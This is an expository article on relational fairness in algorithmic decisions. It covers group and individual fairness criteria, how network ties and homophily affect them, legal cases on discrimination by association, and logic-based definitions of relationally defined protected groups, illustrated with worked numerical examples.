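# Relational fairness: fairness criteria that use network structure, and how they differ from group fairness in classification

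## Group fairness in classification and what a network adds

Relational fairness is a family of criteria for judging the decisions that computer models make about people. Most fairness criteria compare groups defined by an individual attribute, such as gender or age. Relational criteria also refer to ties between people, such as who supervises whom, who knows whom, and how many contacts each person has. Political philosophers use "relational" differently. Relational egalitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes it, concerns citizens' standing toward one another and demands a society without social hierarchies. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) brings "relational equality" in this sense into the debate on algorithms.

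Relational criteria are mostly alterations of older ones, and the older ones are easiest to state for a bank that decides on loans.

### Three group criteria and one individual one

The bank uses a classifier, a model that puts each case into one of a few classes, to approve or refuse applicants. Write Ŷ = 1 if the bank approves, Y = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay, and A for the attribute of concern, here gender. The protected group, the one that a criterion is meant to shield from worse treatment, is women. Suppose 200 people apply, with these results:

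| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 30 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 15 |
| Would default, approved | 15 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 45 | 30 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

The bank approves 45% of the women and 55% of the men, so it misses parity by 10 percentage points. (How large a gap matters is a separate question. Under the "80% rule" of the legal literature, which compares the two rates as a ratio, this bank would pass, since 45 is 82% of 55.)

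Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement, concerns only the people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)

Each side of this equation is a true positive rate. The bank satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 75% of both the women who would repay (30 of 40) and the men who would repay (45 of 60). Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds the same condition for Y = 0, the people who would default. Their approval rate is the false positive rate. It is 25% for both women (15 of 60) and men (10 of 40), so the bank also satisfies equalized odds. If the bank had approved 20 men who would default instead of 10, it would still satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

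The bank passes two criteria and fails the other because a larger share of the men would repay. A group's approval rate is its true positive rate times the share who would repay, plus its false positive rate times the share who would default. For women that gives 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45, and for men 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. When the repayment shares differ, a bank can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, which means approving the same share of people who would repay as of people who would default.

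Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity, which go back to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, it rules out the perfect classifier, since a bank that approved exactly the 40 women and 60 men who would repay would violate it. Second, it permits carelessness toward one group. The bank could keep its decisions on men unchanged and hand out 55 loans to women by lottery, with about 22 going to women who would repay and 33 to women who would default. Approval rates would match, but a woman who would repay would have a 55% chance of a loan, compared with 75% for a man who would repay. This can happen unintentionally if the bank has little past data on women. These are good reasons not to rely on demographic parity alone. But equal opportunity has a practical difficulty too, because it requires knowing Y, and a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have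 repaid.

An auditor can check all three criteria from the eight counts in the body of the table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and attribute. Two banks with the same eight counts therefore get the same result on each criterion, even if their applicants differ in other ways.

Individual fairness starts from pairs of people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume a distance d(x, y) that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier M may use chance, so M(x) is a probability distribution over outcomes, and D measures how far apart two such distributions are. The requirement is

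D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y

This is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the distance between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance between the people. If the only possible outcomes are approval and denial, and D is the usual statistical distance, then D is the difference between the two people's approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

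Giving everyone the same probability of approval always satisfies the condition, so the condition alone does not determine a classifier. Dwork and colleagues have the bank choose the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it, which is a linear program and can be solved quickly. The formula does not use gender, but it can still benefit groups, because the condition guarantees two groups near-equal approval rates exactly when they are close together under d. The results therefore depend largely on d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply it, and they consider justifying the assumption that it is available one of the hardest parts of their framework.

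### Three assumptions

*Fairness in Relational Domains* (Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind attribute-based fairness. The first is that individuals are independent of one another and a simple list of attributes describes each of them. The second is that attribute values define the protected group. The third is that each decision concerns one individual.

The loan table fits all three assumptions, but each is easy to break. If the bank's model uses the repayment records of an applicant's friends, applicants are no longer independent. If the women who fare badly are those whose loan officer is a man, gender alone does not define the disadvantaged group. If the bank becomes a peer-to-peer lending site that suggests lenders to borrowers, its decisions concern pairs of borrowers and lenders. The assumptions have nevertheless persisted. In the doctoral thesis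 *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) still names treating people as isolated data points as one of the field's two main limitations.

### A network of six applicants

Here are six loan applicants, with a line between any two who know each other. Ana, Bea and Cleo are women; Dan, Emil and Finn are men.

```
Ana --- Cleo --- Dan --- Emil
   \   /            \
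    Bea              Finn
```

Each person is a node, and each line is an edge, or tie. Together they form a graph, or network. A node's degree is its number of ties, so Cleo and Dan have degree 3, Ana and Bea have degree 2, and Emil and Finn have degree 1. A node's neighbourhood is the people directly tied to it, or everyone within a stated number of steps. Finn's neighbourhood is only Dan at one step, Dan, Cleo and Emil at two, and the whole network at three.

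Five of the six ties join people of the same gender. Sociologists call this tendency homophily. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, trace the term to a 1954 study of friendship by Lazarsfeld and Merton. One measure, for which Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a formula in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, is the share of each person's neighbours who have the same attribute value as that person, averaged over everyone. Cleo and Dan score 2/3 and the other four score 1, for an average of 0.89. Random ties would give about 0.4, because each person shares a gender with only two of the other five. Real networks can also be very homophilous. McPherson and colleagues report a 1987 analysis of a US national survey in which only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce.

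None of this changes the eight counts. In *Fairness in Graph Mining*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) draw the same population twice, once with ties spread evenly across two groups and once with ties mostly within each group. They point out that traditional fairness criteria cannot distinguish the two.

Ties matter more when the model itself uses them. A graph neural network predicts something about each node, or each pair of nodes, by combining a node's features with those of its neighbours. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) describes one layer in three steps: gather the neighbours' features, pool them (by adding them up, for example), and pass the result through a learned function. If a layer only averaged a person's income with the neighbours' incomes, and Finn earned 20,000 and Dan 50,000, Finn's new value would be 35,000. If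 Dan then got a raise of 10,000, Finn's value would go up by 5,000, which might be enough to get Finn a loan. With a second layer, Finn's value would also depend on Cleo's and Emil's incomes, and with a third, on everyone's.

Deleting gender from the applicants' files does not keep it out of a model like this, because in a homophilous network most of the information that reaches Ana comes from women and most of the information that reaches Emil comes from men. Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect with two groups whose features are evenly spread at first but whose representations diverge once information travels mostly along ties within each group.

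### Where ties can enter a criterion

A fairness criterion can use network ties in five ways. Ties can define the protected group, determine whom a person is compared with, or define what makes people "similar". The criterion can also apply to decisions about pairs of people rather than individuals, or require equal treatment of people in different network positions.

First, a network allows a protected group to be defined by people's ties as well as their attributes. Farnadi and colleagues imagine an organization in which younger women with older male supervisors have worse chances of promotion than their male counterparts. Identifying these women requires data on who supervises whom and on the supervisors' gender and age. Farnadi and colleagues describe such groups with pairs of logical formulas, which they call discriminative patterns. They then compare the two groups' rates, as in ordinary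 group fairness. Attribute-based fairness is the special case in which the formulas mention no ties. Among the six applicants, a bank could ask whether women who know no man (Ana and Bea) do worse than women who do (Cleo).

A criterion can instead keep the groups as they are and change whom each person is compared with. Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian (2020), in *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective*, start from the observation that people judge their own outcome by the outcomes of those they know. Suppose all six applicants are equally creditworthy and the bank approves only Cleo and Emil. One woman in three and one man in three get loans, so demographic parity holds. The bank refused both Bea and Finn, but Bea knows Cleo, who got a loan, while Finn knows only Dan, who didn't. Two of the men do at least as well as the average of their neighbours, but only one of the women does.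 Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, argues that such gaps can persist under demographic parity and can grow with homophily. It is debatable whether Bea has been treated unjustly or is only better informed than Finn.

Individual fairness does not specify the distance d, but a network can provide one. Emil and Finn each have Dan as their only neighbour. If d compares lists of neighbours, the distance between them is zero, and the Lipschitz condition requires the bank to approve both with the same probability, whatever they earn. The decisions in the previous paragraph violate this, since Emil got a loan and Finn did not. *FairExpand* (2025) states the general principle that nodes that are similar in a graph under some specified measure should receive similar predictions. Finding d is still difficult, and the earlier methods that *FairExpand* reviews all assume that someone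 already knows how similar every pair is.

A service that suggests new contacts predicts which pairs of people should be connected, a task called link prediction. The corresponding fairness criterion is dyadic fairness, which *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) describes as balanced treatment of within-group and cross-group pairs. A model that reproduced the six-person network exactly would link five of the six same-gender pairs and one of the nine mixed pairs. A perfectly accurate model can therefore fail dyadic fairness, just as a perfectly accurate model of repayment can fail demographic parity.

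The remaining possibility is to treat a node's position in the network as the source of disadvantage. *RawlsGCN* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that a common type of graph neural network predicts less accurately for nodes with few ties. In many real networks, most nodes have few ties, so good average accuracy may reflect accurate predictions for a well-connected minority. Kang and colleagues group nodes by degree, or number of ties, and ask for a balanced loss, meaning similar prediction error in every group. Luo and colleagues class such requirements as "structural fairness", separate from both group and individual fairness.

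Some of these criteria use no attributes, and others combine them with ties. Farnadi and colleagues' example uses gender and age as well as supervision, and dyadic fairness depends on whether two people belong to the same group. Comparison with neighbours can be done with or without attributes. Bea's complaint involves none, but counting satisfied women and men requires gender. Similarity criteria normally use no attributes, and the survey *Graph Learning* (2025) distinguishes individual from group fairness on this basis. Criteria that sort nodes by degree also use none, so they can miss a gender disparity, as the six applicants show. A model that is wrong about Emil, Ana and Cleo and right about the rest is correct for half of the applicants at every degree. Its accuracy is therefore the same for well-connected and poorly connected applicants, but it is wrong about two of the three women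 and only one of the three men.

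## The case for taking relationships into account

Some disadvantages depend on a person's ties, and a decision rule can satisfy attribute-based criteria while leaving them in place. The argument for relational criteria is that a fairness audit should detect these disadvantages, so it needs criteria that refer to ties. Few people doubt that not knowing the right person can keep someone from getting a job, and it is easy to show that comparing women with men can miss this. Most of the disagreement is about whether an audit should try to detect such disadvantages.

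### Jobs, loans and police lists

Hiring through contacts is the most familiar case. Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd (2014), in *Networked Employment Discrimination*, describe human resources managers who check LinkedIn to see whether a candidate knows anyone at the company. They also report that Google asked candidates to list everyone they knew there, presumably on the theory that people with similar networks fit in. A candidate who knows nobody there is at a disadvantage, regardless of skill. *Networking Away the American Dream*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, cites surveys suggesting that most hiring decisions come from network referrals. Because people's contacts tend to resemble them, a workforce of well-off white men will mostly refer other well-off white men. Neither work measures how much a missing contact lowers a candidate's chances, and Rosenblat and colleagues call many of their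 questions speculative.

The evidence on credit is thinner. A patent that Facebook obtained in 2015 describes a lender who looks up the credit ratings of an applicant's contacts and rejects the application if the average is too low. Of the six loan applicants in the previous section, Emil and Finn know only Dan, so this rule would reject them both if Dan's rating were too low. But the patent is not evidence that any lender works this way. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fairness research on networks, cites a 2016 paper by Wei and others as having shown that credit scoring from social networks discriminates against some groups. That paper is a mathematical model of borrowers and lenders, which explains how such harm could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

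In policing, the best-known example is a list that Chicago's police began using in 2013 and abandoned in 2019. The pilot version ranked people by their ties to homicide victims, counting two people as tied if police had arrested them together. The aim was to find likely victims of violence. *What World Are We Building?* (boyd, 2015) describes officers approaching people on the list to scare them into staying out of trouble. A 2016 RAND Corporation evaluation found that the 426 people on the pilot list were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The people on the list thus got more police attention because of their associates, but no measurable protection.

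An essay by danah boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick, *The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2014), gave this kind of harm its name. *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (Madden, Gilman and colleagues, 2017), which Levy and Marwick co-wrote, summarizes the essay's argument that social media data are valuable to marketers, employers and police partly because they show whom a person is connected to and resembles. The 2017 article argues that people are now held accountable for their contacts' behavior as well as their own. It predicts that the poor will suffer most, because segregation in housing, schools and jobs also shapes who knows whom online. This is plausible, but the article's survey covers phone use and privacy habits and does not trace any decision to a person's contacts.

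Decisions can also do harm by preventing people from forming ties. *The Structuring Work of Algorithms* (boyd, 2023) gives the example of software that assigns shifts so that workers rarely get to know one another, which makes it harder to form a union.

### How neighbours reveal a hidden attribute

Ties can do indirect damage too, by giving away an attribute that someone has removed from the file. Suppose half of all applicants are women and each tie joins two people of the same gender with probability h, independently of the other ties. If an applicant has f contacts who are women and m who are men, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the applicant is a woman:

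P(woman) / P(man) = (h / (1 − h))^(f − m)

With h = 0.7, an applicant whose only contact is a woman has a 70% chance of being a woman. If the applicant has five contacts and all are women, the probability is 98.6%. At h = 0.5, contacts provide no information about the applicant's gender. Below 0.5, as in a network of mostly heterosexual couples, they are informative again, but an applicant whose contacts are mostly women is more likely to be a man.

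This calculation requires knowing the contacts' genders. If gender is deleted from everyone's file, it can still be guessed, but less accurately. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men work part-time. Guessing that part-time workers are women and everyone else is a man is right 60% of the time. Now suppose h is 0.9 and each applicant has 20 contacts. A woman's contact works part-time with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38, and a man's with probability 0.22. On average, a woman has 7.6 part-time contacts and a man has 4.4. Guessing that applicants with six or more part-time contacts are women and the rest are men is right about 78% of the time.

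A graph neural network that averages the features of a person's neighbours computes almost exactly this signal. If past loan officers favored men, a model trained on their decisions will tend to give the signal weight, even if nobody intends it to. A lender could also give it weight on purpose. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas discusses a similar worry, that a company could guess customers' race from the music they like and then refuse them loans. The law already forbids this, but enforcement relies on keeping information about race out of the decision, and a company can get around that by inferring race from other data.

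Models can infer a sensitive attribute from a person's neighbours, which is a strong argument against relying on deleting that attribute. It is a weaker argument for relational criteria, because ordinary demographic parity can often catch the problem. If the bank's model infers gender from contacts and rejects the people it classifies as women, approval rates for women and men will usually differ, and an auditor who has the gender data will see the difference. Relational criteria are needed for disadvantages that don't show up in that comparison.

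### What a gender comparison can miss

Such disadvantages are easy to construct. Suppose a company's promotion decisions satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds for women and men. If it promoted a woman who has only male managers and passed over an equally qualified woman who has a woman among her managers, swapping the two decisions would change none of the counts on which the three criteria depend. The company could repeat such swaps until the refusals fell almost entirely on women who have only male managers, and still pass all three tests.

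In *A Declarative Approach to Fairness in Relational Domains*, Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor (2019) explain how something like this might happen without anyone planning it. In their example, a company bases promotions partly on managers' opinions. Top managers have too many subordinates to review each one, so the system infers their opinions from those of the people below them. If some reviewers favor employees of their own gender, race or religion, the opinions inferred for managers higher up can include that bias. The harm to an employee then depends on who reviews them and where those reviewers are in the hierarchy, as well as on the employee's own gender. The company is imaginary, and Farnadi and colleagues test their method on synthetic data, so the example shows how bias can spread but not how often it does.

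For groups like this one, a tie can be treated as one more attribute. The company could add a column to its personnel file, "all managers are men", and run the usual comparison on it, which is essentially what Farnadi and colleagues do. But the column also describes the employee's managers. Someone has to decide that it matters and build it from other people's records, and it can change when a manager leaves, even if nothing about the employee has changed. A company that audits only the attributes it already records will not have it. Calling the tie an attribute is therefore a matter of terminology, since the company still needs the ties to build the column.

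### Discrimination by association in law

Courts have also considered whether someone can suffer discrimination because of another person's characteristic. Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary at a London law firm, was the main carer for a disabled son. According to Brightmine's *Coleman v Attridge Law and another Case C-303/06 ECJ*, she alleged that the firm refused to let her return to her old job after maternity leave and denied her the flexible hours it allowed parents of non-disabled children. She also alleged that someone suggested she was "lazy" when she asked for time off to care for her son. In *S. Coleman v Attridge Law and Steve Law* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the EU directive on equal treatment in employment, which bans direct discrimination and harassment on the ground of disability, protected Coleman even though she was not disabled herself.

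The ruling did not extend to the directive's articles on reasonable accommodation and positive action, as CMS Law-Now's *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008) notes. In September 2025, the Court extended carers' protection in the Bervidi case (C-38/24), which concerned an Italian worker who had asked for fixed hours to care for a severely disabled son. The Court held that the ban on indirect discrimination also covers such carers, and that employers must make reasonable accommodation for them unless the burden is disproportionate.

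In CHEZ (C-83/14), which the Court decided in 2015, the connection was a shared neighbourhood rather than a tie to one particular person like Coleman's. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had mounted the meters in a mostly Roma district six to seven metres above the ground, where customers could not read them, compared with about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district and was not Roma, complained. The Court held that the EU's race equality directive protects people who suffer a disadvantage together with an ethnic group, even if they do not belong to it.

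UK law now contains a rule based on CHEZ. Under section 19A of the Equality Act 2010, in force since January 1, 2024, a person without a protected characteristic can claim indirect discrimination if a policy puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage and puts the claimant at "substantively the same disadvantage". The claim fails if the policy is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

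Under American employment law, workers have been able to challenge a neutral practice that has an unequal effect by race or sex since the Supreme Court's decision in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). *Networking Away the American Dream* describes a case in which a court let a Black attorney challenge a supervisor's favoritism on this basis. Such claims are hard to win, because Congress in 1991 required plaintiffs to identify the "particular employment practice" behind the disparity, and a habit of hiring friends of friends is hard to isolate. An executive order of April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give these cases low priority, although workers can still sue.

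These rules give relational criteria only limited support, because they all require a protected characteristic somewhere: the son's disability, the neighbours' ethnicity or the attorney's race. None of them protects a person merely for having few contacts, or the wrong ones. In 2023, boyd complained that antidiscrimination laws "have no conception of networks" because they start from classes of people. Coleman and CHEZ show that this is too strong for Europe, where the law still starts from a class but extends protection along ties. Jonker, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, observes that nearly all philosophers and judges take discrimination to mean different treatment because of a socially salient trait, and that liability for discrimination by association does not seem to fit this view.

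### Should an audit look for these disadvantages?

A lender might argue that if people whose friends default are more likely to default themselves, ignoring contacts makes predictions worse, and other borrowers pay for the extra losses. Greater accuracy would address some of the complaints in Barocas's survey of objections to data mining. Some critics object to false inferences, such as a health insurer concluding that someone who looked up deep fat fryers has bad eating habits. But greater accuracy would not satisfy critics who object even to correct inferences, on the grounds that accurate predictions can perpetuate inequality or undermine institutions, such as insurance, that depend on sharing risks.

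Some companies have acted on the second complaint. Rosenblat and colleagues report that Evolv, a recruiting software company, found that employees who lived far from work were more likely to quit. Evolv kept distance out of its hiring algorithms anyway, because using it could harm applicants from disadvantaged communities.

Accuracy is also harder to establish when decisions generate the data. Barocas describes the worry that police find more crime wherever they patrol more, which seems to justify the patrols. A list built on joint arrests could have the same problem, because closer attention to the people on it leads to more arrests, which create more ties and raise their associates' scores.

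Contacts sometimes do predict risk, and banning their use would have real drawbacks, but an audit does not require a ban. In American law, an employer whose practice has an unequal effect must show that it is job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can still win by proposing a less harmful alternative. The Court took a similar approach in CHEZ. It accepted that preventing fraud and abuse was a legitimate aim, but left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company needed to raise every meter in the district, including those of customers who had never tampered with one. A relational audit can likewise show where a justification is required. It is best done before a system goes into use. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven could not throw out a promotion exam for firefighters after Black candidates had scored poorly. As Rosenblat and colleagues note,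 the city could have changed the exam's design beforehand.

The argument that people should bear the consequences of ties they choose has some force for a person who keeps committing crimes with the same partners, but little for most of the cases above. Employers choose who supervises whom, Coleman did not choose her son's disability, and *Networking Away the American Dream* argues that the networks people are born into largely explain their careers. Even friendship is only partly a choice. When boyd mapped teenagers' networks on MySpace, she found friendships divided by race within supposedly integrated schools. It also takes two people to make a tie, so Finn can stop seeing Dan but cannot make a banker want to be friends. Even a free choice does not always forfeit protection, since the law protects religious converts.

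Treating contacts as a choice also affects which contacts people choose. In the model by Wei and others, people who want better credit scores form fewer ties and associate more with people like themselves. This may make scores more accurate, but it may also make the network more fragmented. It harms the people whom others drop, who are likely to be those who already had the lowest scores.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. To place Cleo in the group of women who know a man, an auditor needs to know that she knows Dan and that Dan is a man. In a real network, Dan might never have applied for a loan or agreed to share any information. The audit would have to record people's associations, even though it is meant to protect them from being judged by those associations. Another database would be a significant burden on the people Madden and colleagues worry about most, who already live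 under more surveillance than others.

One reply is that not collecting data also does harm. Boston University's *Toward Evidence-Based Antiracist Policymaking* (2022) argues that refusing to measure racial inequities at best preserves them, and that a predictive policing algorithm can discriminate through zip codes without data on race. Companies have less principled reasons for not collecting such data. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* points out that an organization that knows people's sensitive categories is exposed to liability if it then uncovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it.

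Differential privacy can also protect people's data by adding random noise to statistics, so that the results barely depend on any one person's record. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* examines a version of this for demographic data and concludes that it can strengthen fairness work but does not remove all the risks of collecting the data. This protection is harder to provide in networks because removing one person can change which groups other people belong to. If Dan's record is removed, his three ties disappear too, and Cleo moves from the women who know a man to the women who do not. Removing a very well-connected person could move hundreds of people between groups, so hiding that person's presence takes much more noise.

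The strength of the privacy objection depends on what data the decision-maker already has. An employer already knows who supervises whom and usually knows everyone's gender, so auditing promotions by manager requires little or no new data. A lender that scores applicants by their contacts has already intruded on those contacts' privacy, so protecting it is a weak reason not to check the results. But a bank that uses only income and repayment history would have to collect data on its customers' friendships solely for the audit. In that case, the objection seems decisive to me unless there is already good evidence of a serious problem.

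The last difficulty is deciding which network positions should define a protected group. Everyone has some position in a network, and almost any position is a disadvantage for some purpose, so protecting all of them would protect nobody in particular. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person's ties define 1,024 possible groups. If an auditor tested each group for unequal treatment at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 would appear to face discrimination even if the company treated everyone alike.

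Coleman and CHEZ suggest a workable limit, which is to base protection on a recognized characteristic, such as disability or ethnicity, of at least one person in the relationship. Women with only male managers would qualify, but people who merely dislike their manager would not. The auditor should also name the groups before looking at the results and give a reason to expect harm to each, as Farnadi and colleagues do with biased reviews. Requiring a recognized characteristic excludes people with few contacts, so the case for protecting them has to rest on something else, such as getting poorer predictions or hearing about jobs later. It also excludes boyd's shift workers, since software that keeps all workers apart need not treat any recognized group worse than another. Labor law may help them more than a fairness criterion could.

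## Protected groups defined by relationships

To check whether a company passes over people whose managers are all of a different gender, an auditor needs an exact rule for who is in that group. Farnadi and colleagues write such rules in first-order logic, a formal language for describing individuals, their properties and the relations between them. They presented these definitions in 2018 with an example about academic conferences, and again in 2019 with the promotion example from the previous section.

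### From statements to groups

The smallest unit is an atom, which applies a predicate to one or more arguments. Female(v) is an atom about one individual, and Manager(u, v) is about two, meaning that u is a direct or indirect manager of v. Replacing every variable with a name gives a ground atom, such as Manager(Gina, Hal). An interpretation assigns a truth value to every ground atom, so a company's database is in effect an interpretation.

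Formulas combine atoms using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if ... then" (→), "for every u" (∀u) and "there is a u" (∃u). A variable is free if no "for every" or "there is" governs it. If v is the only free variable in a formula F[v], the formula states a condition that each individual either meets or does not meet. The individuals who meet it are the formula's population. For example, the population of

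∀u (Manager(u, v) → ¬SameGroup(u, v))

is everyone whose managers all belong to a different group from their own.

A discriminative pattern is a pair of such formulas, (F1, F2). F2 states who takes part in the comparison, and F1 divides them in two:

- protected group: everyone for whom F1 ∧ F2 is true
- unprotected group: everyone for whom ¬F1 ∧ F2 is true

A decision atom d(v), such as ToPromote(v), represents the decision. It contains exactly one variable, so the framework covers decisions about individuals but not about pairs.

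In the conference example, the organizers worry about student authors from less prestigious institutes. F2 is Student(v), and F1 is the condition that v has no affiliation with a top-ranked institute, so the comparison is between students with no top-ranked affiliation and students with at least one. Non-student authors are in neither group. In the promotion example, F2 is Employee(v) and F1 is the formula above. The protected group is employees who have no manager from their own group (of their own gender, for instance), and the unprotected group is employees who have at least one.

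The wording of a formula can have unexpected effects, even in a company of five people. Gina, Iris and Jo are women, and Hal and Ken are men.

```
       Gina
      /    \
    Hal    Iris
   /   \
  Jo   Ken
```

Hal is in the protected group because his only manager is a woman. Ken is not, because his manager Hal is a man. Jo reports to a man but is also outside the group, because Manager includes indirect managers and Jo's indirect manager, Gina, is a woman. In any company with a single head, this definition leaves out every other employee of the head's gender. An auditor who thinks the immediate manager matters most needs an atom that covers only immediate managers, which would put Jo in the group. A condition on all of a person's managers is automatically true if the person has none, so Gina, the head of the company, counts as protected. Adding "v has a manager" to F2 removes her from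 the comparison.

### Three measures of the gap

Once the groups are settled, the rest is counting. Let n1 and n2 be the sizes of the protected and unprotected groups, and let a and c be the numbers of people refused in each. The refusal rates are p1 = a/n1 and p2 = c/n2. Farnadi and colleagues use three measures:

- risk difference: RD = p1 − p2
- risk ratio: RR = p1 / p2
- relative chance: RC = (1 − p1) / (1 − p2)

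Risk here means the risk of refusal, and relative chance compares success rates. Under perfect parity, RD is 0 and both ratios are 1. Because perfect parity is rare, the definition allows a tolerance δ between 0 and 1. A process is δ-fair if RD lies between −δ and δ, or if the chosen ratio lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For relative chance with δ = 0.2, the lower limit of 0.8 is the 80% rule.

The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose a company promotes 1% of the protected group and 4% of the unprotected group. RD is 0.03 and RR is 0.99/0.96 = 1.03, so the company passes both tests with δ = 0.05. But RC is 0.25, because a protected employee has a quarter of an unprotected employee's chance of promotion. When success is rare, RD and RR can hide a large disadvantage. The ratio windows also treat the two groups unequally. An RC of 0.25 is within the window for δ = 0.75, but if the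 two promotion rates were swapped, RC would be 4, which is outside the window for every permitted δ.

In 2018, Farnadi and colleagues linked RD to British law, RR to the EU's Court of Justice and RC to American law. These attributions are loose, and their reference for American law is a list of United Nations declarations and conventions.

### A company that passes on gender

Two imaginary companies each have 100 women and 100 men below the head. For simplicity, each of these employees has one immediate manager, and only that manager counts.

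| | Employees | Promoted by company A | Promoted by company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with no woman manager | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Women with a woman manager | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Men with no male manager | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Men with a male manager | 80 | 28 | 29 |

Company A promotes 30% of the women and 30% of the men, which is exact demographic parity. But it promotes only 7 of the 70 employees without a same-gender manager (10%), compared with 53 of the other 130 (41%). The refusal rates are p1 = 63/70 = 0.900 and p2 = 77/130 = 0.592, so

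- RD = 0.900 − 0.592 = 0.308
- RR = 0.900 / 0.592 = 1.52
- RC = 0.100 / 0.408 = 0.245

The company is δ-fair only if δ is at least 0.31, 0.52 or 0.76, depending on the measure. Comparing women with men doesn't reveal this because two differences cancel out. Women are more likely than men to lack a same-gender manager, but women who have one do better (50%) than men who have one (35%).

Company B has the reverse problem. It promotes 21 of the 70 employees without a same-gender manager and 39 of the other 130, which is 30% of each, so RD is 0 and both ratios are 1. But it promotes 20% of women and 40% of men. With gender as the pattern, RD is 0.2, RR is 1.33 and RC is 0.5. Company B's figures are a little contrived, since men with a woman as manager do best of all, but the same problem can arise without that feature. If both relational groups contained the same proportion of women, a company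 could promote 20% of women and 40% of men in each group and still pass the relational test. The relational test therefore cannot replace the gender test. Subgroup fairness, which compares every combination of groups, would detect the disparity in both companies.

The groups may differ in qualifications, so a gap of 10% to 41% does not prove bias. The pattern only defines the groups, and an auditor can then apply other group criteria to them. *Fairness-Aware Relational Learning and Inference* (Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor, 2018) lists several that depend on errors, including equal opportunity. Suppose company A promoted only qualified people. If half of each group was qualified, it promoted 20% of the qualified employees in the protected group and 82% of those in the unprotected group. If only 10 of the 70 protected employees and 76 of the 130 unprotected employees were qualified, it promoted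 about 70% of the qualified employees in both groups. The company would pass equal opportunity only in the second case, where the remaining question would be why so few people without a same-gender manager qualify.

### Where the relationship goes

If F1 is an atom with one argument, such as Female(v), and F2 also involves no ties, the test is ordinary demographic parity, so attribute-based parity is a special case of the relational definition.

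F2 matters even in this simple case. In 2018, Farnadi and colleagues made it a statement that is always true, so it excluded nobody. In 2019 they used Applicant(v) instead. Suppose the bank in the first section, which refused 55% of women and 45% of men, also lists 20 loan officers in its database, all men and none with a loan. If F2 excludes nobody, the officers count as men without loans. The refusal rate for men then rises to 65 out of 120, or 54%, which almost eliminates the gap with women.

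F2 can also include the relationship. To describe young women with older male supervisors, Farnadi and colleagues define F1 as Female(v) and F2 as the condition that v is young and has an older male supervisor. This compares the women with young men who also have older male supervisors. Moving the supervisor condition into F1 would compare them with all other young employees, including young women without older male supervisors.

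Among employees with a male manager, Company A promotes 10% of women and 35% of men. Among those with a female manager, it promotes 50% of women and 10% of men. The original pattern combines these two opposite gender gaps into one disadvantage for employees without a same-gender manager.

Something similar can happen in a graph neural network. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, study the share of a person's neighbours who are in the same class as that person, where the class is what the model predicts, such as an occupation. In their simplified model, two people of the same class and with the same kind of neighbourhood, but of different genders, receive scores whose difference is proportional to

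1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)

Here d is the number of neighbours, h is the share of all ties that join people of the same class, and α is these two people's own share minus h. With d = 10 and h = 0.6, the expression is 3 for a typical neighbourhood, 9 if the two people's share is 0.9, and −3 if it is 0.3. A negative value means the model favours the other gender. An average over everyone could hide both gaps, as it does in company A. In experiments on three real networks, Loveland and Koutra found that unfairness rose by up to 24% when the neighbourhoods in the test data differed from those in the training data.

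### Is a relationship just another attribute?

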